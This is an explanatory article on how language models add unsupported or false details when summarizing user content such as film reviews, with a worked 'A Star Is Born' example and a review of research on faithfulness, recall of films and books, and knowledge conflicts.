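# Hallucinated facts in language-model summaries of user content

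## What it means for a summary to contain facts its source does not

Large language models are computer programs, trained on very large amounts of text, that produce text in reply to requests. People often ask them to summarize something a person wrote, such as a product review, a forum post or a conversation. The summaries often contain statements the writer never made. For example, a summary of a film review may give the film's title, director or cast when the reviewer mentioned none of them. Some of these additions are correct and some are wrong, but none comes from the text the model received. Researchers usually call them "hallucinations", a word they use in two senses.

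Suppose a reviewer posts the following, without naming the film:

> A rock singer who drinks too much hears a young woman sing and puts her on stage. Her career takes off while his falls apart. I cried.

A model asked for a one-sentence summary returns this:

> The reviewer loved Lady Gaga and Bradley Cooper in *A Star Is Born* (2018) and cried. The film is about a hard-drinking rock singer whose career falls apart as the performer he discovered succeeds.

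The case is invented, but *A Star Is Born* suits it because Hollywood has made the film four times. The reviewer mentions a rock singer, which rules out the 1937 and 1954 versions, where the couple work in the movies. The review fits the other two equally well. In 1976 Kris Kristofferson played the failing singer and Barbra Streisand the woman he finds in a bar, and in 2018 Bradley Cooper and Lady Gaga played much the same pair. Even the title is a guess, though a good one, because *Aashiqui 2*, a 2013 Bollywood film inspired by *A Star Is Born*, also has a drinking singer and a woman he discovers.

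The source is the text given to the model. It supports a statement if it makes that statement or entails it, meaning that the statement must be true whenever the source is true. The summary's statements fall into the following groups, depending on which film the reviewer watched.

| Statement in the summary | Reviewer watched the 1976 film | Reviewer watched the 2018 film |
|---|---|---|
| A hard-drinking rock singer falls as the woman he discovered rises | supported | supported |
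| The reviewer cried | supported | supported |
| The film is *A Star Is Born* | true but unsupported | true but unsupported |
| It is the 2018 version | false | true but unsupported |
| Lady Gaga and Bradley Cooper play the leads | false | true but unsupported |
| The reviewer loved the two of them in it | false | unsupported, and only the reviewer knows |

The review and the summary are identical in both columns. Only the film the reviewer watched differs, and the model had no information about that beyond the review. A film database would not show which film it was, though it would confirm that Gaga and Cooper starred in the 2018 film.

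The claim that the reviewer "loved Lady Gaga" is a different sort of addition from the title and the cast. The reviewer reported crying, which is not the same as loving the film, let alone two performances in it. Opinions of a performance can also be mixed, as when Roger Ebert thought Streisand miscast in the 1976 version but forgave her everything when she sang. So even if the reviewer did watch the 2018 film, the summary attributes an opinion to them that they never expressed. A reader who knows which film is under review can look up its cast, but would have to ask the reviewer to confirm the opinion.

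### Faithful and factual

A statement in a summary is *faithful* if the source supports it, and *factual* if it is true of the world. The two properties vary independently, which gives four combinations. To illustrate all four with the example, suppose the reviewer watched the 1976 film and added the sentence "She even wins an Oscar" to the review. The reviewer has misremembered, because the heroine wins a Grammy in the 1976 film and an Oscar in the 1937 and 1954 films.

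"The singer drinks too much" is now both faithful and factual. "The heroine wins an Oscar" is faithful, because the reviewer wrote it, but it isn't factual. "The film is *A Star Is Born*" is factual but not faithful, and "Lady Gaga plays the heroine" is neither.

A model might also write "Grammy" where the reviewer wrote "Oscar", which makes the summary accurate about the film but not about the review. Researchers call this disagreement between the source and what the model learned in training a *knowledge conflict*. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives a simpler example, in which a passage states that water has a smell and a summary calls water odorless.

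An *unsupported detail* is any statement in a summary that the source neither states nor entails, whether or not it is true. In an encyclopedia article, the main concern would be whether such a detail is factually correct. But a summary of someone's writing should reflect what they wrote, including errors such as the reviewer's mistake about the Oscar. A reader might want to know about that mistake when deciding how far to trust the review.

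### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

Unfaithful statements are of two kinds, whose usual names come from *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020). An *intrinsic* hallucination misstates what the source contains. An *extrinsic* hallucination adds something that a reader could neither find in the source nor infer from it. Paraphrases and sound inferences count as neither. The paper's running example is a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, whom the Conservatives had picked to run for mayor of London against Sadiq Khan. One system's summary called Khan a "former London mayor", an intrinsic error because it wrongly joins a person and an office that are both in the article. Another system gave Goldsmith the first name Nigel, an extrinsic error because that name appears nowhere in the article. In the film example, Lady Gaga's name is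 an extrinsic hallucination, while making the young woman the drinker would be an intrinsic one.

Maynez and colleagues measured how common each kind was in one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. Four summarization systems of the time each summarized every article, and the introduction written by a BBC journalist served as a fifth summary. Three trained annotators marked every span the article did not support, and a summary counted as hallucinated only if all three had marked at least one of the same words. By that rule, between 73 and 79 percent of the machine summaries contained a hallucination. Between 63 and 72 percent had an extrinsic hallucination, which adds information, and 17 to 20 percent had an intrinsic one, which misstates the article.

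The journalists' sentences did no better, with about 77 percent containing unsupported material. Nearly all of it was extrinsic, since an opening sentence often carries facts that the rest of the article does not repeat. The four systems had trained on about 200,000 pairs of this kind, so they learned from examples in which a summary normally adds facts.

The annotators then looked up the unsupported material in Wikipedia and on Google, and most of it was wrong. About one in nine of the best system's hallucinated summaries were true, or 7.8 percent of all 500 summaries. For the other three systems, between 3 and 7 percent of the hallucinated summaries were true. These figures undercount true details, because the annotators counted a summary as true only if they found evidence for everything in it. In the Goldsmith case, one system correctly supplied the year of the election, 2016, which the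 article omitted, but its sentence counts as false under this rule because it also invented a Conservative MP called Zac Goldwin.

The study's comparison of two systems with nearly the same design is more informative than its overall rates. One system started from random values and the other from BERT, a model already trained on a large body of general text. The system built on BERT added unsupported material almost as often as the other, but its hallucinated summaries were nearly twice as likely to be true. The general training seems to have improved the accuracy of the additions much more than it reduced their number. The study's rates come from small systems published between 2017 and 2020, which learned to summarize from a single news collection, so they don't show how often a current model adds facts to a review.

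Maynez and colleagues noted that researchers disagreed about whether a summary may include background knowledge that is not in its source. They considered it acceptable if it is correct and improves the summary. This is reasonable for news, where adding the year of an election helps the reader. It works badly for a review, because people and programs use the summary to find out what one person thought. A correct cast list does not help with that, and it can make an invented opinion about the cast look better founded than it is.

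### Two meanings of one word

Whether "Lady Gaga" is a hallucination depends on the definition. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a page for general readers, defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". The research paper of the same name (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the same sense, but notes that others mean text with no grounding in the training data or the prompt. By OpenAI's definition, Lady Gaga's name is a hallucination if the reviewer watched Streisand, but not if the reviewer watched Gaga. By the definition of Maynez and colleagues, it is a hallucination either way.

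Much of the disagreement about how to define hallucination comes from the different tasks people were studying. Kalai and colleagues asked a model for the first author's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates. The model had no source text, so falsehood was the natural standard. A summary always has a source. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) describes each definition as a choice of reference that fixes what is true, plus a rule for which reference takes precedence when references conflict. For a summary of user content, the reference is the user's text, and it takes precedence over any other.

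Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue in *HalluLens* that hallucination and factuality should be kept separate. They point out that judging factuality requires an authority outside the model, whereas hallucination can be judged against the model's training data and input. If a document gives Cape Town as the host of the 2024 Olympics and a model asked what the document states answers "Paris", the answer is true but still a hallucination. If a model whose training data end in 2023 names Tokyo as the latest Summer Games, the answer is out of date but not a hallucination. They also redefine "extrinsic" to mean inconsistent with the training data, and widen "intrinsic" to include anything the input does not support. Under these definitions, Lady Gaga's name changes from an extrinsic hallucination to an intrinsic one, since the training data surely link her to the film.

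Other writers combine the two senses. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, use the term for content that is incorrect, contradictory, or fabricated without a reliable basis. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) argues for "confident incorrect response" as the single definition, and reports that only 35 percent of recent papers on the subject use it. The word itself is also disputed because it comes from psychiatry, where it means perceiving something that is not there. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews the objection that a model does not misperceive anything but generates text without regard to whether it is true.

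The phrase "factual hallucination" is worse still, because it has two opposite meanings. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, use it for true additions, and *FFE-Hallu* (2026) still does. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, use it for false statements, as does *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (2025). "True but unsupported detail" is clumsier but has only one meaning. From here on, "hallucination" means content that the source does not support, "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" have their 2020 senses, and false statements are called false.

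How much an unsupported detail matters depends on the *downstream task*, meaning what someone uses the summary for next. A website might feed the summary of the film review to a film recommender, store it in a search index, sort it by topic or show it to other customers. If the reviewer did watch the 2018 film, the added title could help someone searching for it, but the added love of Lady Gaga in the same sentence could fill the reviewer's recommendations with her other work.

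### How a model writes a summary

A language model writes one *token* at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the program takes in everything so far: the request, the review and whatever part of the summary already exists. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, usually from among the most probable, adds it to the end and runs again. If $x$ stands for the request and the review together, and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the summary, the probability of the whole summary is

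$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The probability of each token depends on the review and on the tokens the model has already written. If the summary so far reads "The reviewer loved Lady", then "Gaga" is a very likely next token almost regardless of what the review contains. Once "Gaga" is added, "Bradley Cooper" and "2018" become likely too, and "Streisand" becomes unlikely, so one early guess can lead to several related details. The review affects the summary only through these probabilities, and the basic procedure does not check a token against the review before adding it.

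Hallucination depends more on how a model's probabilities come about than on its working token by token. Kalai and colleagues point out that human speakers also produce one word at a time. The probabilities depend on the model's *weights*, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. The systems that Maynez and colleagues tested learned to summarize from example summaries, and their training aimed to make each word of the example as probable as possible. This rewards a summary for resembling the examples, so it rewards faithfulness only as far as the examples are faithful.

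A model learns many facts about films by predicting text about them. Its *parametric knowledge* is the set of facts it can produce from its weights without the input supplying them. In the running example, the drinking, the discovery and the tears come from the input, while the mention of Lady Gaga comes from the weights.

A model's parametric knowledge, meaning what it learned in training, is more reliable for some facts than others. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower limit on the error rate for arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern a model could use to work them out. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The cast of a film that took $440 million at the box office appears far more often than that, but the cast of a student short might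 appear only once, and a model can name its actors just as fluently.

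## How a model recognizes a film or book and recalls facts about it

The review of *A Star Is Born* never names the film, so the model can include "Lady Gaga" in its summary only if it connects the plot with a particular film and recalls who starred in it. Treating these as two steps, identification and recall, is useful because they fail for different reasons. However, the model has no separate routine for either, and a summary can include an actor's name without giving the title.

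Suppose a model always names the likeliest film, and that this is the right film 80 percent of the time. Suppose also that when it has the right film, it recalls the cast correctly 95 percent of the time. If a wrong film never has the right cast, then

$$P(\text{cast right}) = P(\text{film right}) \times P(\text{cast right} \mid \text{film right}) = 0.8 \times 0.95 = 0.76.$$

These illustrative numbers show how a model can give the wrong cast in almost a quarter of its summaries even if it gets only one cast in twenty wrong for films it has identified correctly. In every 100 summaries, 24 have the wrong cast, 20 of them because the model named the wrong film.

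A recall error may affect only one fact, such as the year, while misidentifying the film tends to make the year, director and cast all wrong. Suppose a model identifies the right film 80 percent of the time and then recalls each of those three facts correctly 95 percent of the time, independently of the others. All three are right in $0.8 \times 0.95^3$, or about 69 percent, of summaries. If the three facts were unrelated and each right 76 percent of the time, all three would be right in only 44 percent. The added facts therefore tend to be right together or wrong together, which makes a wrong identification hard to notice. For example, if a model mistakes an earlier version of *A Star Is Born* for the 2018 one, a film database would still confirm that Lady Gaga, Bradley Cooper and 2018 belong together.

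An average of 80 percent can also hide very uneven results for different reviewers. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a review is about a given film depends on how well the film fits the review and on how common reviews of that film are:

$$P(\text{film} \mid \text{review}) \propto P(\text{review} \mid \text{film}) \times P(\text{film}).$$

The 1976 and 2018 versions fit the invented review equally well, so only the second factor separates them. If four in five such reviews are about the 2018 film, always guessing 2018 gives the most correct answers, but it is wrong for every review of the 1976 film. A model's estimate of how common each film is comes from its training text, which may not resemble the site where the review appeared. On a forum for fans of 1970s cinema, the same guess could be wrong most of the time.

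### Recognizing a work without its name

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes early examples of remembered facts in summaries. Researchers at OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 to summarize a book section by section and then summarize the summaries. Raters noticed facts that the passages did not contain. In one case the model used the fact that Leia is Anakin Skywalker's daughter, which the *Star Wars* passage did not mention. In another it replaced a fictional actor's name with a real actor's.

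The model also summarized *The Ballad of Songbirds and Snakes*, a prequel to the *Hunger Games* trilogy, and mentioned characters from the trilogy who do not appear in the prequel. The prequel came out in 2020, too late to be in the model's training data. The model evidently connected the text with the series and recalled facts from the other books.

The researchers then tried a version of Harry Potter in which they had renamed many characters. The model's summary still turned "you-know-who" into "Voldemort", which was wrong because Voldemort had a different name in this version. Changing the names removed the most obvious clues but left the plot, the setting and the phrase "you-know-who", itself a strong hint. So replacing the names in a text does not necessarily stop a model from recognizing it, and the model may restore the original names. Wu and colleagues gave these cases as anecdotes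 and did not count how often such cases occurred.

Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues (2025) measured recognition more systematically in *OWL*. They gave several models passages from 20 novels, averaging about 60 tokens each, and asked for the title and author. On average, the models got both right for 63.8 percent of the English passages. Masking a character's name or shuffling all the words lowered accuracy only modestly.

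The researchers also used software to translate the passages into six languages, including Yoruba and Tahitian, in which they could find no published translation of the novels. GPT-4o still identified the novel for 69.4 percent of these passages. It cannot have relied on wording it had seen before, although about half of the passages contained a character's name. When the researchers hid that name and asked for it, GPT-4o supplied it only 6.3 percent of the time. This task is much harder than naming a film's star, so the low figure does not apply to recalling casts. But it does show that a model can identify a work reliably and still get details about it wrong.

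A review gives different clues from a passage of a novel, because it is in the viewer's words and covers only what the viewer chose to mention. It is closer to the posts in which people describe a film or book whose title they have forgotten. *Browsing Lost Unformed Recollections* (2025) is a set of 573 such "tip-of-the-tongue" questions. The best systems that could use tools did only marginally better on them than the language models inside those systems. People who ask such questions remember the work only vaguely, so a review written soon after watching should usually be easier to identify. Models can also recognize a film from a description in practice. LLM-Rec, a method that uses a model to enrich item descriptions for a recommender, named a film that its input had left unnamed.

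### Recalling facts about a known work

Researchers can test recall separately from recognition by giving a model the title. Bamman, Chang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films* with 61 sound films, all box-office successes in the United States and released no later than 1963. Team members watched the films and wrote 779 four-option questions, such as why a murderer does not leave the scene of the crime right away. They then gave three frontier models only the title, the year and the question. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 40.7 percent correctly, Gemini 3.1 Pro 39.4 percent and GPT-5.5 38.8 percent. Random guessing would give 25 percent.

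If a model either remembers an answer or guesses at random, a score of 40 percent means it remembers about one answer in five, since $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.4$. The true share is lower if the wording of the options gave some answers away. Bamman and colleagues also cite a 2025 test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66.3 percent when given only the title and release date, where chance was 50 percent. By the same calculation, it remembered about a third of those answers.

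The three models' memory was strongest on topics that people often discuss when they write about films, such as symbolism and the portrayal of social groups, and much weaker on specific visual details. Reviewers write about the same topics, so if a model summarizing a review adds a remembered observation about the film's symbolism, readers could easily mistake it for the reviewer's own.

The same study found signs that remembered facts enter a model's descriptions of a film even when the model is given the film. Gemini 3 Flash captioned the scenes, and other models answered questions using only the captions. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to do better on films about which Gemini could answer more questions unaided, with a correlation of 0.37. Bamman and colleagues concluded that Gemini's knowledge of the films had influenced its captions. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the correlation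 for GPT-5-mini was only 0.22, which could be chance, and some films may have had easier questions.

Older models often failed to recall a film's cast even when they had the title and year. *InterrogateLLM* (Yehuda, Malkiel and colleagues, 2024) asked models for the casts of 3,000 films and compared each answer with the cast list in a film dataset. It divided the number of names that appeared in both lists by the total number of different names across the two, and counted any score under 80 percent as a hallucination. GPT-3 failed on 37 percent of the films, and two sizes of Llama 2 failed on 72 and 87 percent. The test is strict, since a list of five actors with one wrong name scores four out of six, or 67 percent. Even so, the 95 percent in the illustration above would have been too high for these models.

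Models recall enough about famous books to summarize the entire plot. Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Evaluating book summaries from internal knowledge in Large Language Models*, gave six models only a title and an author, and had the same models grade the summaries against SparkNotes study guides. Summaries of most books averaged between 6 and 7 out of 10, where a 6 meant that a summary had most of the major plot points but missed key details or characters.

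Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, asked whether language models summarize a book better after reading it than from memory. They chose 25 classics and had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each write five summaries of each book from memory and five from the full text. A model then compared every summary from memory with every summary from the text. Each book's score could range from −25, if the judging model always preferred the summary from the text, to +25, if it always preferred the one from memory. On average, it preferred the summaries from the full text for both models, and many books scored below −20.

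For some books, though, summaries written from memory beat those written from the full text. When Gemini wrote the summaries, the ones from memory won for *Hamlet* and *The Divine Comedy* with scores of 19 to 25. Summaries from memory also won most of the comparisons for *Ulysses* and, for *The Count of Monte Cristo*, won some by more than 20 points. This is partly because models handle long and unusual texts badly. Gemini left some of its full-text summaries of *The Divine Comedy* incomplete, and *The Count of Monte Cristo* is almost half a million words long. Film reviews are far too short to cause this problem.

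The scoring also favored summaries written from memory in one respect, because the judges had to choose the more complete summary, not the more accurate one, and an invented episode could make a summary seem more complete. The prompt that came with the full text told the models not to use prior knowledge of the book, but the experiment could not establish whether they complied.

*Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of accuracy. Nine models summarized 150 novels, sometimes with the text and sometimes from the title and author alone. Another model then matched each summary sentence to the chapters it described. About 23 percent of the sentences written from memory matched no chapter, compared with about 5 percent of those written with the text. A sentence without a match isn't always false. In summaries written by people for Wikipedia, 9 percent of sentences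 had no match, often because they gave background such as the year a novel is set. But the researchers also read the unmatched sentences and found that the smaller models invented more without the text.

An older test on films found a smaller benefit from the text. *ScreenWriter* (Mahon and Lapata, 2024) compared film summaries by Llama 3.1 with Wikipedia's plot summaries. Wikipedia supported 50.4 percent of the facts in the model's summaries when it had only the title, and 48.8 percent when it had the full script. The script did raise the share of Wikipedia's facts that the summaries included, from 43.0 to 52.7 percent. The comparison probably favors memory, because Wikipedia's plot summaries are likely to have been in the training data. Still, a model can summarize a well-known film this accurately from memory, so an accurate summary is poor evidence that the model relied on the text it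 received.

### Obscure works, remakes and new releases

Most of these tests used works that people have written about a great deal. Recall is worse for subjects that appear less often in the training data, and Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, have measured how much worse. They studied scholarly references, not films. They asked 38 models for ten publications on each of 24 topics, some with millions of publications and some with fewer than 50, and checked whether the publications existed and whether the details were right. For the 16 models they analyzed most closely, the quality of recall roughly followed the formula

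$$\text{quality} = \sigma(\alpha \log_{10} P + \beta \log_{10} S + \gamma).$$

Here $P$ is the number of weights in the model and $S$ the number of publications on the topic, which stands in for how often the topic appears in the training data. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and the researchers fitted $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to the data. Model size and topic frequency together explained 60 percent of the variation in quality.

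Smith and colleagues suggest that this happens because a model stores more facts than it has separate dimensions for, so the facts overlap and interfere with one another. In their account, a model recalls a fact when the fact's signal is stronger than the interference. Facts that appear often in training have stronger signals, and larger models have less interference. They say their data fit this account but don't rule out others. If the same is true of films, even a small model should recall the cast of a blockbuster, while only a large one should recall the cast of a film that few people have written about.

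A model can fail to recall a fact that is stored in its weights. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the text that precedes it in the Wikipedia article. They counted it as recalled if the model could also answer ordinary questions about it. The table gives the results for Gemini 3 Pro.

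| Gemini 3 Pro | Most-visited fifth of pages | Least-visited fifth of pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled when answering at once | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Gain from reasoning before answering | 11.3 points | 20.1 points |

The model had stored almost as many of the rare facts as of the popular ones, but it had much more trouble recalling them. It could produce some stored facts only when the context resembled the training text. A detailed review resembles other reviews of the same film, so it might bring out a fact that a plain question would not, though Calderon and colleagues did not test this. Even the least-visited pages they used were on Wikipedia, where many short films and self-published books have no page.

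Recall also depends on the direction of the question. A model may correctly answer where the band Oasis played its first show but fail to answer which famous band first played at the Boardwalk club. Without reasoning first, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of stored facts when the question followed the order of the original text and 74 percent when it reversed that order. Naming a film from its plot is probably more like the reversed question, because articles usually give the title before they describe the story. Reasoning before answering reduced GPT-5's gap from 9 points to 2, so models that reason are likely to identify more films from a few clues. In multiple-choice form, the reversed questions were no harder than the others. Listing possible titles in a request might therefore make a film easier to recognize than asking for a summary alone.

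With remakes, a model also has to tell similar works apart. *RPDR* (2026), a paper on answering questions about rarely mentioned facts, notes that models are prone to confuse such facts with more popular ones. The 1976 *A Star Is Born* shares its title and much of its plot with the 2018 version, which has probably received far more coverage online. That coverage makes a model more likely to identify the film as the 2018 version. Even when a summary correctly identifies the 1976 film, the coverage makes the model more likely to follow the title with Lady Gaga's name than Barbra Streisand's.

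A film released after a model's training data end is not in its weights. The model can still recognize a familiar series, a director's habits or a common plot and supply facts about an older film, as the OpenAI model did when it filled a new prequel with characters from the trilogy. Gracenote's *Hallucinations* (2026) says models are especially likely to make mistakes about recent releases and lesser-known titles, among other cases, and that they confuse films and shows with the same title. Gracenote sells film and television metadata, so it has a commercial interest in persuading companies not to rely on a model's memory. It rates the risk of error as low for actors and medium for directors and release years, but gives no error rates to support these ratings. It also says a model may credit a small film to a more famous director.

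Readers usually cannot tell from the wording that a model's recall was weak. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on rare facts, reports that models often answer questions about them with fluent false statements instead of expressing uncertainty. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue that having a model leave out facts in which it has little confidence would also remove many correct ones, because confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones well enough. In the studies they reviewed, a correct answer typically had a 70 to 85 percent chance of receiving a higher confidence score than an incorrect one, where random scores would give 50 percent. In a simulation near the bottom of that range, reducing the error rate from 25 to 5 percent meant discarding 52 percent of the correct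 answers.

That is a serious drawback for a system built to answer questions. It matters much less in a summary of a review, where leaving out a correct cast list that the reviewer never gave does little harm.

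## How remembered facts compete with the source as the summary is written

When the model recognizes *A Star Is Born* and recalls its cast, "Lady Gaga" becomes a possible next word in its summary of the review. The model writes the name only if it is probable enough compared with whatever else it could write there.

That depends on both the review and the model's memory, and a simplified calculation shows how the two influences combine. A language model gives each possible next token a score, and the odds between two tokens depend on the difference between their scores. Suppose that each score is the sum of a part $s$ from the source and a part $m$ from memory. For two tokens $a$ and $b$,

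$$\frac{p(a)}{p(b)} = e^{(s_a + m_a) - (s_b + m_b)}.$$

Suppose the reviewer wrote that the heroine wins an Oscar, but the model has a Grammy in memory. If "Oscar" scores 4 from the source and 1 from memory, and "Grammy" scores 0 and 3, the odds are $e^2$, or about 7 to 1, in favor of "Oscar". Now suppose the summary has reached the words "The film stars" and the reviewer named no actors. "Lady Gaga" and "Barbra Streisand" then both score 0 from the source. If they score 3 and 1 from memory, the odds are also about 7 to 1 in favor of "Lady Gaga", but they depend on memory alone. Real models don't separate source and memory this neatly, but memory still has more influence when the source doesn't supply the fact.

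In the knowledge conflict over the Oscar, the source and the model's memory supply competing words for the same place in the sentence. The source doesn't name any actors, so it supplies no alternative to "Lady Gaga". It can keep her name out of the summary only at an earlier point, if the model writes "the film" instead of a title or ends the summary without a sentence about the cast.

A model can therefore follow the source in every conflict and still add facts, because it may fill gaps in the source from memory. Such a model would report the Oscar correctly but also name Lady Gaga. Most experiments test conflicts, partly because they are easy to score. The researcher knows both candidate answers in advance and only has to check which one the model gives.

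### When the source contradicts memory

The standard test comes from Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. They took questions paired with passages that answered them, and replaced the answer throughout each passage with another name, date, number or place. For example, they changed a passage stating that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917 to say that it declared war on Taiwan. When asked for the country's opponent in World War I, a model that answers "Taiwan" has used the passage, while one that answers "Germany" has used its memory.

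The researchers kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly from the original passage. They then calculated a *memorization ratio*,

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of altered passages for which the model gave the original answer and $p_s$ the share for which it gave the substitute. If a model gives the original answer 20 percent of the time, the substitute 48 percent and something else 32 percent, the ratio is 20/68, or 29 percent. The 32 percent does not affect it.

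The main model was T5, an early text-generating model from Google. After training on questions people had typed into Google search, it rarely gave the substitute answer more than half the time and went back to the original up to 20 percent of the time. After training on questions about news articles, it went back to the original up to 75 percent of the time. For the search questions, the memorization ratio was 29.5 percent on questions from the training set but 1.5 percent on new questions with unfamiliar answers. The ratio also rose with model size. On familiar material, it went from under 15 percent with 60 million weights to at least 50 percent with 11 billion.

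Longpre and colleagues read 40 of the answers that matched neither the original nor the substitute, and found that 19 were inventions that did not appear in the passage. In one case, they had altered a passage to say that the restaurant name "El Pollo Loco" meant "Chile", and the model translated it as "the oiled bird". Some errors probably came from clumsy substitutions, since human graders found the expected answer in 82 percent of the altered passages, compared with 91 percent of the originals.

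A model can have a low memorization ratio without reading carefully. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that the model may never have known the original answer, in which case no memory was competing with the passage. A correct answer given with the passage in view does not show that the model already knew it.

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, checked for this problem in 31 models from four families, with up to 32 billion weights. They gave each model a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for the capital of Poland. The main test used 47,299 such prompts about 218 countries, and smaller tests covered athletes, companies, languages and book authors. The models gave the remembered answer 30 percent of the time for capitals and 18 percent for authors. But several of the smaller models could not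 name any author even without a false statement in the prompt, so they followed the text only because they had no remembered answer to give. Larger models generally relied more on memory, although the strength of this trend varied between families.

In the same study, Fouilhé and colleagues also tested text that was closer to a review than a one-line falsehood is. When they replaced the false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on it, all 31 models became more likely to follow the text. The increase ranged from 1 to 57 percentage points, with a median of 19. If the same is true of reviews, a summary is more likely to include the heroine's Oscar when the reviewer describes her Oscar night at length than when the reviewer mentions it in passing.

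The distance between the statement and the question had no consistent effect. When the researchers inserted 128 tokens about plant cells between the two, one Pythia model followed the false statement 93 percent of the time, up from 29 percent. In a related test with the same filler placed before the statement, the figure was 41 percent, so the extra length alone did not explain the jump. Most Pythia models with more than a billion weights behaved similarly. But with the inserted text, one Ministral model followed the statement 39 percentage points less often, and one Qwen3 model 28 points less often.

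The wording of the question mattered even more. Qwen3-14B never gave the remembered capital when the prompt was formatted as a question and answer, but it did so 95 percent of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is", or the same words for another country. A percentage for how often a model follows its source therefore means little without the exact prompt. The tests also left out the usual chat formatting and allowed ten tokens for an answer, a setup that suits older models better than ones that reason at length.

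A user's wording also affects how readily a model accepts a claim. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026), Du, Kümpel and colleagues put 3,462 false facts into 19 kinds of wording and tested 18 models. Commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" persuaded the models more than average, while hedged statements and reports of someone else's belief persuaded them less. Reviewers often hedge, and a model may be more likely to override "I think she wins an Oscar" with a remembered fact than it would a flat assertion.

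Recent models still often follow a text that contradicts what they learned in training. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham and Tran (2026) gave two models questions along with facts from a knowledge graph, a database of linked statements, and corrupted the fact that held the answer. Among the questions each model could answer correctly without any context, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B answered only 8 percent correctly with the corrupted facts, and Llama-3.1-8B answered 12 percent. Llama mostly declined to answer instead of repeating the error.

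All these tests use questions about the world. A model that answers "Warsaw" after reading that Poland's capital is London has arguably done the right thing, because the question was about Poland. A summary is meant to report what the writer wrote, so a request for one should favor the source more strongly.

### When the source is silent

Research on question answering often lets models use memory when the supplied text lacks the answer. Pham and Tran describe a family of methods that rely on the supplied text and use the model's own knowledge only to fill gaps or locate conflicts. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) instructed models to copy the answer from the text if it was there and otherwise to answer from memory. This is sensible for question answering, because someone who asks a question usually wants an answer, but a model summarizing a review under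 the same rule would add a cast list if the review lacked one.

The closest measurements of what models add when the source doesn't cover something come from open-ended requests. For *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models* (2024), Tao, Hiatt and colleagues gave nine models true sentences about a topic and asked them to write about it. About 70 percent of what the models wrote came from the sentences and about 30 percent from elsewhere. A follow-up, *Lost-in-the-Later* (Tao, Hiatt and colleagues, 2025), tested six models in English, Spanish and Danish with up to 50 sentences from Wikipedia. The researchers split each response into small statements and used another model to judge whether each one followed from the supplied sentences. Nearly the same standard determines whether a detail in a summary is unsupported.

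For 20 of the topics, they also made versions with names and places swapped so that every sentence was false. The table gives the percentage of each model's English statements that the supplied text supported.

| Model | True sentences | Altered sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.3 | 65.0 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 76.3 | 66.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.1 | 68.3 |
| OpenAI o3 | 49.6 | 46.3 |
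| Qwen3 235B | 55.3 | 52.9 |

When the text contradicted facts the models remembered, the share of their statements that it supported fell by 2 to 11 percentage points. But even when nothing in the text was false, it didn't support about a quarter of the statements from four of the models, or about half of those from the two reasoning models. Most of the unsupported statements were therefore additions unrelated to any conflict between the text and remembered facts.

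Unsupported statements became more common toward the end of a response. When the model had only 10 or 20 sentences to work from, the share of unsupported statements was high throughout. One likely reason is that a model uses up the supplied facts and keeps writing. Most reviews are short, so asking for a long summary could have the same effect.

These percentages are probably too high for summaries, because the prompt asked the model to "tell me about" the topic, which left it free to add what it knew. The prompt also named the topic, whereas a model reading an untitled review has to identify the film first. Finally, the method counts any statement not entailed by the text as coming from memory, including loose inferences and plain errors.

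*Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) reports that making words more probable if the source supports them works especially well for summaries and for questions where memory adds to the source. Where memory and the source contradict each other, methods that suppress memory are often better. This is further evidence that a source that is silent about a remembered fact presents a different problem from one that contradicts it.

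### Recall and copying inside the model

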